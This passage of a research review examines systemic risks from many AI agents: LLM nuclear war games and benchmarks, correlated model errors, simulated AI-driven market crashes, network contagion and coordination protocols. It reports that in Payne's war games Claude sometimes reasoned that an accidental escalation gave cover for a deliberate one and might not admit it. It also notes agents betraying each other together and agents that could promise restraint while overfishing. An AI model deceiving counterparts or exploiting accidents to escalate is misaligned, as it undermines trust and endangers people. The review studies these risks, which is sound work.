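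It is weakest in cyber conflict, where an attack arrives almost as soon as someone decides to launch it. In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine two states that use AI agents for hacking and defence. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it further into the network, and the defending agent learns that striking back works better than blocking. If the fight damaged computers that warn of nuclear attack, the state that owned them might think a nuclear strike was coming, and the cyber conflict could set off a slower but much worse one.

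### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The three models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would replace it with a more violent one, and only that model was told that the change was accidental.

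At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical weapons or went further | Games in which it threatened an all-out strike or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
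| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule escalated less extreme choices.

Eight of the options were concessions of various sizes, but no model chose any of them during the tournament. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

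GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference. If deadlines do have this effect, a negotiating protocol that imposes short ones could make some agents more dangerous.

The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. The models could make public statements, but no game could end in a negotiated settlement. But the rules did not force anyone to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither copy used a nuclear weapon in 40 turns. Payne calls 21 games too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

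### How the question changes the answer

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) uses many more questions but no game. Eight models from American and Chinese developers advised a state in 151 scenarios written by experts. Half of the scenarios concerned a crisis or war, and in these the model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The others dealt with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers changed the country and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. They put each one to every model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

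In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers.

Several changes to the prompt affected the results:

- **Asking again:** a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others.
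- **Changing the country:** the average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States.
- **Adding pressure:** sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

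Differences between countries may reflect their actual policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and models advising China often mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The low agreement between runs is harder to excuse. Scharre worries that a machine could not follow a vague order such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war". Current language models can interpret such an order, but Jensen and colleagues show that they may interpret it differently from one run to the next.

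The fixed options on arms control also let models only cooperate or refuse, which ruled out the conditional offers that matter for negotiation. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Unlike the players in Payne's games, these models suggested deals when the format allowed it.

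### What these results say about deployed systems

Models used nuclear weapons far more often in Payne's games than in the benchmark, although GPT-5.2 took part in both. The two figures measure different things, since a model has many turns to use a weapon in a game but only one in a benchmark question. The games also rewarded escalation. A model's behavior in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in another.

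Neither study can estimate the chance of a war. Both used general-purpose models without the documents, tools and instructions that a defence ministry would add. The studies also reveal little about the software that steers a drone or aims a missile defence, which follows much narrower rules. It is unclear how differently people would behave from the models, because Jensen and colleagues did not give their scenarios to human experts. However, they cite an earlier simulated US–China crisis in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

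The studies are more informative about AI advisers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but an AI adviser could still influence the options those people see. If its recommendation changes because of a deadline or an added sentence, or when the same question is asked again, a commander with a few minutes to decide has no way of knowing that. Ministries could at least test for this before a crisis by asking the same question many times.

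### Rules of the road for uncrewed craft

The argument that automated contact could calm a crisis starts from an agreement between people, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their warships and military aircraft should behave near each other. According to Shugart, the agreement made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe but did not end them, and Soviet ships were still shouldering American ones aside in the 1980s.

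Horowitz and Scharre propose a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Under one possible rule, no autonomous craft would fire unless fired upon. In the example of the disputed island, B's drones would then ignore the jamming and the exchange would end. Other measures include lights or radio signals that show how autonomous a craft is, areas that autonomous craft may not enter, and a hotline for incidents.

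Such rules avoid a difficulty with Tennenholtz's programs, which cooperate only after reading each other's code. A navy will not show its code to a rival, but the rival can see whether a drone boat gives way. Shugart is more cautious about what observation can prove. Outsiders can check a craft's position, lights and everyday manoeuvres, but not readily whether a person is steering it or what its programming tells it to do when attacked. A drone might follow the no-first-shot rule for years and then receive different software on the day a war begins.

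States also break rules that put their forces at a disadvantage. Before the First World War, the law of the sea required warships to follow set procedures before attacking merchant ships. Submarines had to surface to comply, which exposed them to attack, and their crews soon stopped complying. Shugart adds that such agreements prevent accidents but do not stop deliberate escalation. Chinese and Indian troops fought deadly clashes on their border from 2020 despite several agreements, although limits on weapons there may be why they used fists and clubs instead of guns.

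Existing rules often do not cover craft without crews. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it. According to CNAS's *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), these actions would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Shugart doubts that a better rule would have prevented the collision, since a state that wants to break a rule can still do so. TWZ's *Chinese destroyers encounter with U.S. drone boat highlights future rules of engagement* reports that Chinese warships have also met American-made drone boats. They have not fired on the boats, but it is unclear how a warship should respond to one.

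One country can adopt some of these rules without waiting for the other. Breaking Defense reports that experts in a wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution thought the United States and its allies should do so even if China refused or cheated. A drone that behaves predictably is less likely to cause an accident, whatever the other side does.

### What governments have agreed

The agreements in force mostly help people understand one another. In 2014, Pacific navies including China's adopted a code for unexpected encounters at sea. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* describes a legally non-binding draft that gives crews coloured flares and a list of English phrases to use. The United States and China also signed rules for air and sea encounters that year, and their officers reviewed them in Hawaii in May 2026, according to Particle.news' *US and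 Chinese Navies Hold Candid Maritime Safety Talks in Hawaii* (2026).

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also promised faster work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, the US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

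None of these arrangements lets military machines settle an incident without people. The closest existing system is the automatic radio signal from many ships and aircraft, which only broadcasts their position. Even Shugart's detailed proposals would mainly give uncrewed craft radio frequencies for communicating with crewed ones.

A hotline between people may be too slow for a fight that lasts seconds, and someone has to answer it. Shugart wrote in 2024 that China had often rejected American efforts to restore military links, apparently because it saw them as a reward for good behaviour. A direct link between machines could report an accidental shot before the other side fired back, but the other side would need a reason to believe the message. In Payne's games, the side that had the accident sometimes had a reason not to admit it. Claude sometimes reasoned that an accidental escalation gave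 it cover for a deliberate one.

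## How alike do AI agents behave, and does variety help?

In Payne's war games, models from three companies all declined every concession available to them. The rules of the games pushed them that way, but the result raises a concern beyond war. If agents from different companies tend to make the same choice, many could fail at once without any failure spreading between them. The obvious remedy is a greater variety of models from more companies. Whether that works depends on how alike the agents are and which of their actions cause the harm.

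### Why a million agents can count as two

When many agents estimate what a share is worth, their average comes close to the true value if their mistakes are unrelated, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the agents make.

A *correlation* measures how closely two agents' mistakes move together. It is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always match. For *N* agents whose mistakes are about equally large and have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent decision-makers is:

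*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

This is the size of a fully independent group whose average would be just as reliable. The agents count as *N* when *r* is 0 and as one when *r* is 1. When *r* is 0.5, ten agents count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, and a million count as 1,000,000 / (1 + 999,999 × 0.5), or almost exactly 2. The result can never exceed 1/*r*, so adding agents to a large group barely increases it. Making the agents less alike increases it more, since a million agents with a correlation of 0.1 count as about ten.

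The same arithmetic applies to what agents do. Unrelated trades largely cancel out, but correlated trades add up and move the price.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall result can be worse even if that algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces (described in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). Each employer, for example, might gain by switching to the best program for screening applicants. But if they all do, every employer will misjudge the same strong applicants. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so it matters how alike real models are.

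### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Two good models will share many right answers, so the researchers looked only at questions both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

Two public collections of test results show how often AI models make the same mistakes. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, and the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

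Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

This could weaken the safeguard in the four-layer plan that relies on AI overseers. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated less accurate models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

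Models also make similar mistakes when forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual correlation for human forecasters, but that range comes from other studies, which used different questions. Surprising events also raise the correlation, because everyone who thought an event unlikely errs in the same direction when it happens. These models are now old, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect better ones to differ more.

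Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Any sensible trader buys when a share is cheap, so the researchers removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained and compared what was left. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated trades. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

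Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so this is much weaker evidence than Kim and colleagues'. It could easily miss a company effect as small as the one they found. But both studies found that better models are more alike and that switching companies does little to reduce the similarity.

Ross and colleagues also estimated that averaging any number of models would still leave about half of the variation in a single model's trades. This implies a correlation of about 0.5, at which a million agents are equivalent to two independent ones. They suggest that capable models learn the same patterns from overlapping data, or that training models to give answers people like makes them converge, but they did not test either explanation.

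Developers may make models even more alike by training new ones on the output of a stronger one. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way share more weaknesses, so an attacker needs fewer different attacks to break most of them.

### Copies of the same model

Agents that run on the same model can behave very similarly. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents began building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

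Shared habits did more harm when the agents competed for something scarce. In another experiment, they had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules for such cases. The experiment is a point in favour of negotiated protocols, because even a simple agreement to take turns would have kept the queue moving.

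Communication is not always enough, though. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be copies of Claude. But agents do not always use information that only they have. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that pointed to the right one was known to only one agent. After a discussion, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

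### When agreement helps a market

Similar behavior is harmless, and even useful, when agents agree on something true. Ross and colleagues showed this in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders ran on a language model and the rest traded at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders ran on the language model.

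The researchers then gave the agents eight pieces of false market commentary in every round, all stating that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language-model traders, the price deviated from the true value five to seven times as much as with only random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% without the commentary to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

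Each simulated market contained only one language model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture would have done better. A mixture might not have helped much, because all three models treated the commentary as credible to some extent.

### A simulation of AI wealth advisers

Holding the same opinion is different from selling at the same moment, and the two may need different remedies. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, separated them by simulating a market in which AI agents manage many people's savings. The paper has only simulated results, and its agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models.

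Each simulated day has four steps:

1. Some clients talk to their agents, and more of them do so after a large market move. Those agents update their opinions of 20 shares.
2. The agents shift their clients' money slightly towards the shares they favour.
3. An automatic risk check runs for every client. Half of the agents sell shares when volatility rises above a target. Three in ten halve a client's shareholdings once the portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak.
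4. The agents trade immediately, and their combined orders move prices. Four times as much selling pushes a price down about twice as far.

Kohli took the underlying price movements from 8,312 days of real returns on 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. The providers' market shares come from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the total. The agents manage 5% of the market in the main version and between 1% and 15% in other versions.

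Two agents picked at random have a 66% chance of using the same provider. Based on Ross and colleagues' estimate, Kohli assumes that 48% of the variation in the models' opinions is common to all providers. The correlation between two models' opinions is therefore 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66, or about 0.82. Kohli also assumes that 40% of the variation in an agent's opinions comes from its client's own circumstances, which lowers the correlation between two agents' opinions to 0.6 × 0.82, or about 0.49. The effective number of investors is therefore about two, however many clients the agents have. Dividing the clients among a very large number of providers would raise it only to 3.5.

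Kohli found that agents' trading caused larger market falls when agents managed more of the market, but not when their providers were more concentrated. Kohli measured the five-day fall caused by this trading that only the worst 1% of periods exceeded. It was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5% and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed the fall by 0.2% of its size, far less than the margin of error.

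An agent with a high opinion of one share usually buys it by selling another. When a million agents hold the same opinion and trade together, the first share rises sharply and the second falls sharply, but the market as a whole hardly moves. The risk checks, by contrast, move money out of shares altogether, and they trigger sales at the same time because they all respond to the same measure of volatility.

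Speed made this worse. Kohli compared the AI agents with an older kind of automated adviser that holds the same opinions but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, on different days for different clients. The worst falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the AI agents.

This result depends partly on how Kohli designed the agents, because their opinions normally changed a portfolio only slightly. Real agents might advise everyone to move into cash at once, which is closer to what Breeden warned about. Kohli tested a version of this by making every agent wrongly pessimistic for five days. The market fell by about 1.2%, and having more providers made almost no difference.

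Having more providers did help when only one was affected. False information caused a fall of 1.05% when it reached only the provider with 80% of the agents, compared with 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers. Variety can therefore limit the damage from a hacked or faulty model, but it gives little protection against false information that misleads every model.

### Making the agents sell at different times

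Kohli then changed the automatic rules instead of the models. If every agent sells when volatility reaches 20%, they all sell on the same day. If their limits range from 15% to 25%, the sales spread out and some never happen.

| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| **Vary the limits in the risk rules** | −52% |
| **Spread each trade over five days** | −24% |
| **Cap the agents' total trading on days when it is unusually heavy** | −35% |
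| **All three together** | −63% |
| **Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one** | No clear effect |
| **Add a lot of random noise to each agent's opinions** | +12% |

The three changes together had no measurable cost for clients, and the cap was needed on only 0.7% of days. Varying the limits worked better when agents sold in response to volatility, while slower trading worked better when they sold in response to losses. Random noise, the crudest kind of variety, backfired because it made agents trade far more often, at their clients' expense.

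The combined cut stayed between 59% and 70% when Kohli varied the assumptions about prices, trading and the number of agents. Kohli also replayed real crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three changes, although the second figure is very uncertain. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold early and bought again as markets calmed, so the market's lowest point was 1.5 points higher than without them.

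The model covers only shares in large American companies and leaves out investors who might deliberately buy when the agents sell, or sell just before them. No one yet has data on enough real agents to check the results, so the 63% is better evidence that this kind of remedy helps than of how much it helps.

A regulator that only counted AI providers could miss the risk of market-wide selling. Across 240 simulated economies, Kohli found that the concentration of providers did not help predict later selling. An index built from the agents' total trading and public prices explained 56% of the differences in selling between economies.

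Measuring how alike agents are in calm periods could also mislead. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which separate firms trained agents on similar data for similar goals. Under market stress, the correlation between the firms' investments stayed about the same, but the risk of the firms suffering heavy losses together rose from 39.2% to 79.3%.

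### How much agreement is too much?

Some of the strongest criticism of this research comes from people who helped start it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that nobody can call agreement excessive without first deciding how much to expect. Garg worked on the comparison of 350 models, and Raghavan proved the 2021 theorem with Kleinberg.

Suppose two models each answer half of all questions correctly. If their results were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 50% of the questions. But suppose half of the questions are easy, and each model has a 90% chance of getting any one of them right, while the other half are hard, and the chance is 10%. The two models will then match on 82% of the questions, even if they have nothing in common except the test.

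Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two collections of test results that Kim and colleagues used, this time allowing for the difficulty of each question. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models seemed to agree slightly less than expected.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because the researchers estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models did not seem correlated, but a correlation appeared once models from other companies were added. The researchers could not decide between the two explanations for the first collection. In the second, which has a wider range of models, they found some real similarity, apparently among models with a common developer or origin.

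They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. They therefore recommend that researchers justify their baseline in advance and check whether their conclusions hold under a different one.

For systemic risk, the reason for a shared mistake matters less than the mistake itself. If a million agents misjudge the same news and sell, prices fall whether the news was hard to interpret or the agents had a common flaw. But the remedy depends on the reason. If agents fail together because a problem is hard, switching providers probably won't help, and people might well have made the same mistake.

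### The case for a single algorithm

Even where agents are very alike, the harm may be smaller than it seems. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the common fear that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the people it rejects will never find work.

They reply that the number of jobs stays the same. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, one firm after the other. If both use the same random ranking, a given candidate is left without a job in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If they use separate random rankings, that candidate is left out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, so the chance is one in three either way. A shared algorithm may change who is left out, and it would be unfair if it always ranked one group last, but it doesn't increase the number of people without work.

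In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, 20 firms each chose a language model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas almost everyone would have had at least one if the firms had picked applicants at random. But the popular applicants could each accept only one job, so real firms would have had to move further down their lists. Some of the rejected applicants may also have been unsuited to the work.

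Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect and correct. They accept one objection, that several different algorithms gather more information than one of similar quality. Combining the algorithms into a single system could keep that advantage, but it is unclear whether this would be feasible.

Their main argument does not apply to a financial crash, because it depends on a fixed number of jobs limiting how many people a shared hiring algorithm can leave out. There is no similar limit on how many agents can sell at the same time.

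### What central banks are testing

Kohli's agents follow rules, while Ross and colleagues' agents were language models trading a single asset. Project Logos, a joint study by the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), is meant to combine the two approaches. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents will manage investments in a simulated market, and researchers will compare their decisions with those of rule-based managers under the same conditions. The partners also want to find out whether stress makes the agents act more alike, and plan to explore interventions that could change the agents' behaviour. The project is under way and has not yet reported findings.

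In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gave a warning similar to Breeden's and added that autonomous AI could worsen shortages of ready cash, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports. But financial firms have not yet given agents much freedom to trade. A survey of about 100 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 80% used AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Fewer than a tenth expected agents to carry out trades within the next year. Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing arrangements the firms reported, so a faulty update from one of them could disrupt many firms at once, even if people still made every trade.

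## Do links between agents absorb shocks or spread them?

Agents that run on the same model can fail together even if they never interact. Links add another risk, because one agent's problems can spread to the others, but they also let agents support each other. The same link can absorb a shock or spread it, depending partly on the size of the shock.

### Sharing a loss

Suppose ten delivery agents can each bear a loss of 1 before they go out of business, and one of them loses a shipment worth 8. That agent would go out of business on its own, but if all ten have agreed to share losses equally, each pays 0.8 and they all survive.

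Now suppose the shipment was worth 12. Under the agreement, each agent owes 1.2 and all ten are ruined, whereas only one would have been ruined without it.

The agreement protects the group from any single loss up to 10, the most the ten agents can bear together. If a loss is larger, the agreement ruins agents that had nothing to do with the shipment. This is hard to foresee from the group's history, because the group could recover from each of a hundred separate losses of 8 without any agent failing.

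### Debts between banks

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved a similar result for banks that lend to each other. In their model, each bank earns money from an investment and owes money to other banks and to outsiders, such as depositors and employees, whom it must pay first. If one bank's investment does badly and that bank cannot repay the others in full, they may be unable to pay their own debts.

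The critical size of the loss is *n* × *s*, where *n* is the number of banks and *s* is what each normally has left after paying the outsiders. For ten banks with 1 to spare, the threshold is 10, as in the delivery example. The model then gives these numbers of failed banks:

| How the banks borrow | Loss of 8 | Loss of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **In a ring, where each bank owes one other bank** | 7 | 10 |
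| **Each bank owes all the others equally** | 1 | 10 |
| **Two separate groups of five, with equal debts inside each group** | 5 | 5 |

If a bank in the ring loses 8, it uses up its own buffer of 1 and leaves the next bank 7 short. That bank leaves the next one 6 short, and so on until the shortfall runs out. In the fully linked network, nine banks share the shortfall of 7, and each can cover its part. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that for losses below the threshold, the fully linked network is the most stable and the ring is the least stable. For losses above the threshold, both are the least stable, and a network whose groups are only weakly linked to each other does better.

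The main difference from the delivery agents is that these banks have not agreed to insure one another. The bank that suffers the loss fails even when the loss is only 8, and the others lose only what it does not repay. Outsiders, such as depositors and employees, also absorb part of a large loss. When the loss is 12, splitting the fully linked network into two separate groups saves five banks but raises the outsiders' loss from 2 to 7.

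The basic proof assumes that all banks are the same size, that only one suffers a loss, that their debts to each other are large, and that an investment sold early is worth nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues relaxed several of these conditions. For example, if two banks suffer equal losses at once, the threshold for each loss falls from 10 to 5. Agents that share a model may well make the same damaging mistake on the same day, so their links could become dangerous at smaller losses.

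A regulator would therefore need a rough idea of how large losses will be to choose the safest network. Acemoglu and colleagues showed in an earlier version of the paper that when more than three banks arrange their own loans, the network can end up with too much risk, because each borrower ignores the effect on its creditors' creditors. Agents that negotiate in pairs would have the same reason to ignore the effects on others, even if they bargain well.

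The model covers only unpaid debts, not banks selling the same assets at the same time or withdrawing funding from each other. Those actions are closer to what trading firms did in the 2010 Flash Crash.

### False claims do not shrink when agents share them

When more agents share a financial loss, each one bears less of it. A false claim is not divided this way, because an agent can send the same wrong price to five others as easily as to one.

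Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, worked out when a network can have enough links to be accurate but too few for false claims to spread. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own and combines its answer with its neighbours' by majority vote. If the agents' mistakes are unrelated, each agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

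Each link can also carry a false claim. Like a disease, the claim tends to spread if each misled agent misleads more than one other. Niu and colleagues assume a misled agent exposes each neighbour to the claim 0.12 times on average before someone corrects it. If agents accept the claim on a third of exposures, an agent with 16 links misleads 16 × 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.64 others, and the claim dies out. With more than 25 links, it spreads. If agents accept it on two thirds of exposures, even 16 links give 1.28, so no network can be both accurate enough and safe.

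These numbers are only illustrations, and real agents' mistakes are often related. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn companies running several agents that the agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently (*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025). Sixteen neighbours would then add less accuracy but could still pass on false claims.

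Niu and colleagues also planted a false claim with one of six agents running on xAI's grok-4.3. An average of 0.67 neighbours accepted the claim when each agent had two links, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five. About a third of the exposed neighbours accepted it in each case, but the set-up largely determined that share, because the agents saw a reliability score for each source and consistently followed the source with the higher score. The experiment therefore confirms that more links expose more agents, but it provides little evidence of how readily those agents would accept false claims in ordinary use.

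The result also depends on whether a new link increases how much an agent communicates. If each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its contacts, adding contacts weakens each link, and the threshold for spread stays the same. A protocol could therefore limit how much an agent sends instead of whom it may contact.

Removing links between agents limits the spread of correct information as well as errors. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, had six GPT-3.5 agents answer exam questions together. In some runs they made one agent give a wrong answer, and in others they gave one agent the right answer. They scored how strongly that agent affected the group's final choice. A wrong answer had up to 19% less effect in a chain than in a fully linked group, while a right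 answer had 10.5% more effect in the fully linked group than in the chain. Groups with an intermediate number of links were the most accurate.

Newer models may be better at rejecting false claims. In one Anthropic experiment, an agent used reports from four scouts to make decisions such as which route to take, and one scout lied at a set rate. The agent wasn't told that a scout might lie, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the other scouts' reports. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate on the route decisions, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In Niu and colleagues' formula, halving the share of false claims that agents accept slows the spread as much as halving the number of links, but agents keep the benefit of hearing from each other.

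### When every agent corrects the same error

Agents can also destabilise a system when all their information is true. Suppose a small power grid has a surplus of 100 units, and *N* agents each correct a fraction *k* of whatever error they see. Together they correct *Nk* times the error, so each round multiplies it by:

1 − *Nk*

Suppose there is a surplus of 100 and each agent corrects 10% of the imbalance every round. Ten agents together correct 100%, so the surplus disappears in one round. Thirty agents correct 300%, which turns the surplus into a shortage of 200, then a surplus of 400, and the swings keep doubling. At 10% each, the swings die out only if there are fewer than twenty agents.

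A protocol can prevent this by dividing the correction among the agents. If each of the thirty agents corrects one thirtieth of the error, their corrections add up to 100. This requires the agents to know how many of them there are. If each assumes there are ten and corrects a tenth, the swings return. A company can count its own agents, but counting is harder in an open environment, where agents come and go and one owner can pose as many different owners.

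Dividing the work does not help if all the agents read the same faulty meter. Suppose the grid is balanced, but the meter shows a surplus of 100 units. The thirty agents cooperate perfectly to remove the false surplus and create a real shortage of 100 units. The meter now reads zero, so no agent sees anything to correct. Several independent meters could reveal the fault if the agents compared them.

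### Two ways to coordinate the same agents

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents reacted to the same shortage without dividing up the work, and in one run they sent more than 20,000 requests for each job that got through. Anthropic says that whether a shared forum would prevent this depends on the agents' instructions and motives and on the underlying model's tendency to collaborate.

*Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Cisco, compares two forms of coordination. Under the protocol it describes, agents share their decisions and how those decisions would change if conditions did. A firm ordering 120 units might add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, or 5 fewer if its supplier's capacity improved. Without a central controller, software running alongside each agent combines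 its neighbours' statements and adjusts shared targets, such as how much stock to hold, which the agent uses in its next decision. In the comparison runs, agents told each other only their decisions and reasons, as they might over Google's A2A.

*Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) reports a test in which six identical agents fished the same waters for 35 rounds, each trying to maximise its own catch. The agents coordinated through either ordinary messages or the Ripple Effect Protocol. In both cases, they overfished from the start and drove the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200. With ordinary messages, most agents eventually cut back, but at different times, so one agent's heavy fishing could undo the others' restraint. With the protocol, they cut back at about the same time and let the stock recover.

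| | Ordinary messages | Ripple Effect Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **Fish stock after the crash** | 29 | 701 |
| **Total catch** | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| **Total profit** | $25,324 | $44,100 |

The protocol helped the agents recover from the crash but did not prevent it, and 701 fish is less than a third of the original stock. In an earlier test by Chopra and colleagues, with 12 agents and eight seasons, the protocol kept the fishery viable for two seasons longer, but the stock still collapsed.

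Their supply-chain test is closer to the over-correction example. Four agents played a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer, and each saw only its own stock and its neighbour's orders. Deliveries took time, so an agent that was short of stock could order too much before its earlier orders arrived. When customer demand doubled, agents using ordinary messages swung between ordering too much and too little for more than ten rounds, at a total cost of $7,300. With the protocol, orders settled within three or four rounds and the cost was $4,251. In Chopra's later account of the game, a central controller with full information could have kept the cost to $2,619.

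The protocol's inventors ran all these tests. The 2025 experiments used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and ran each set-up only three to five times. They also assumed that no agent was malicious. That assumption matters most in the fishery, where agents state what they would do but don't promise to do it. An agent could say that it would hold back if others did, then fish heavily while the others held back.

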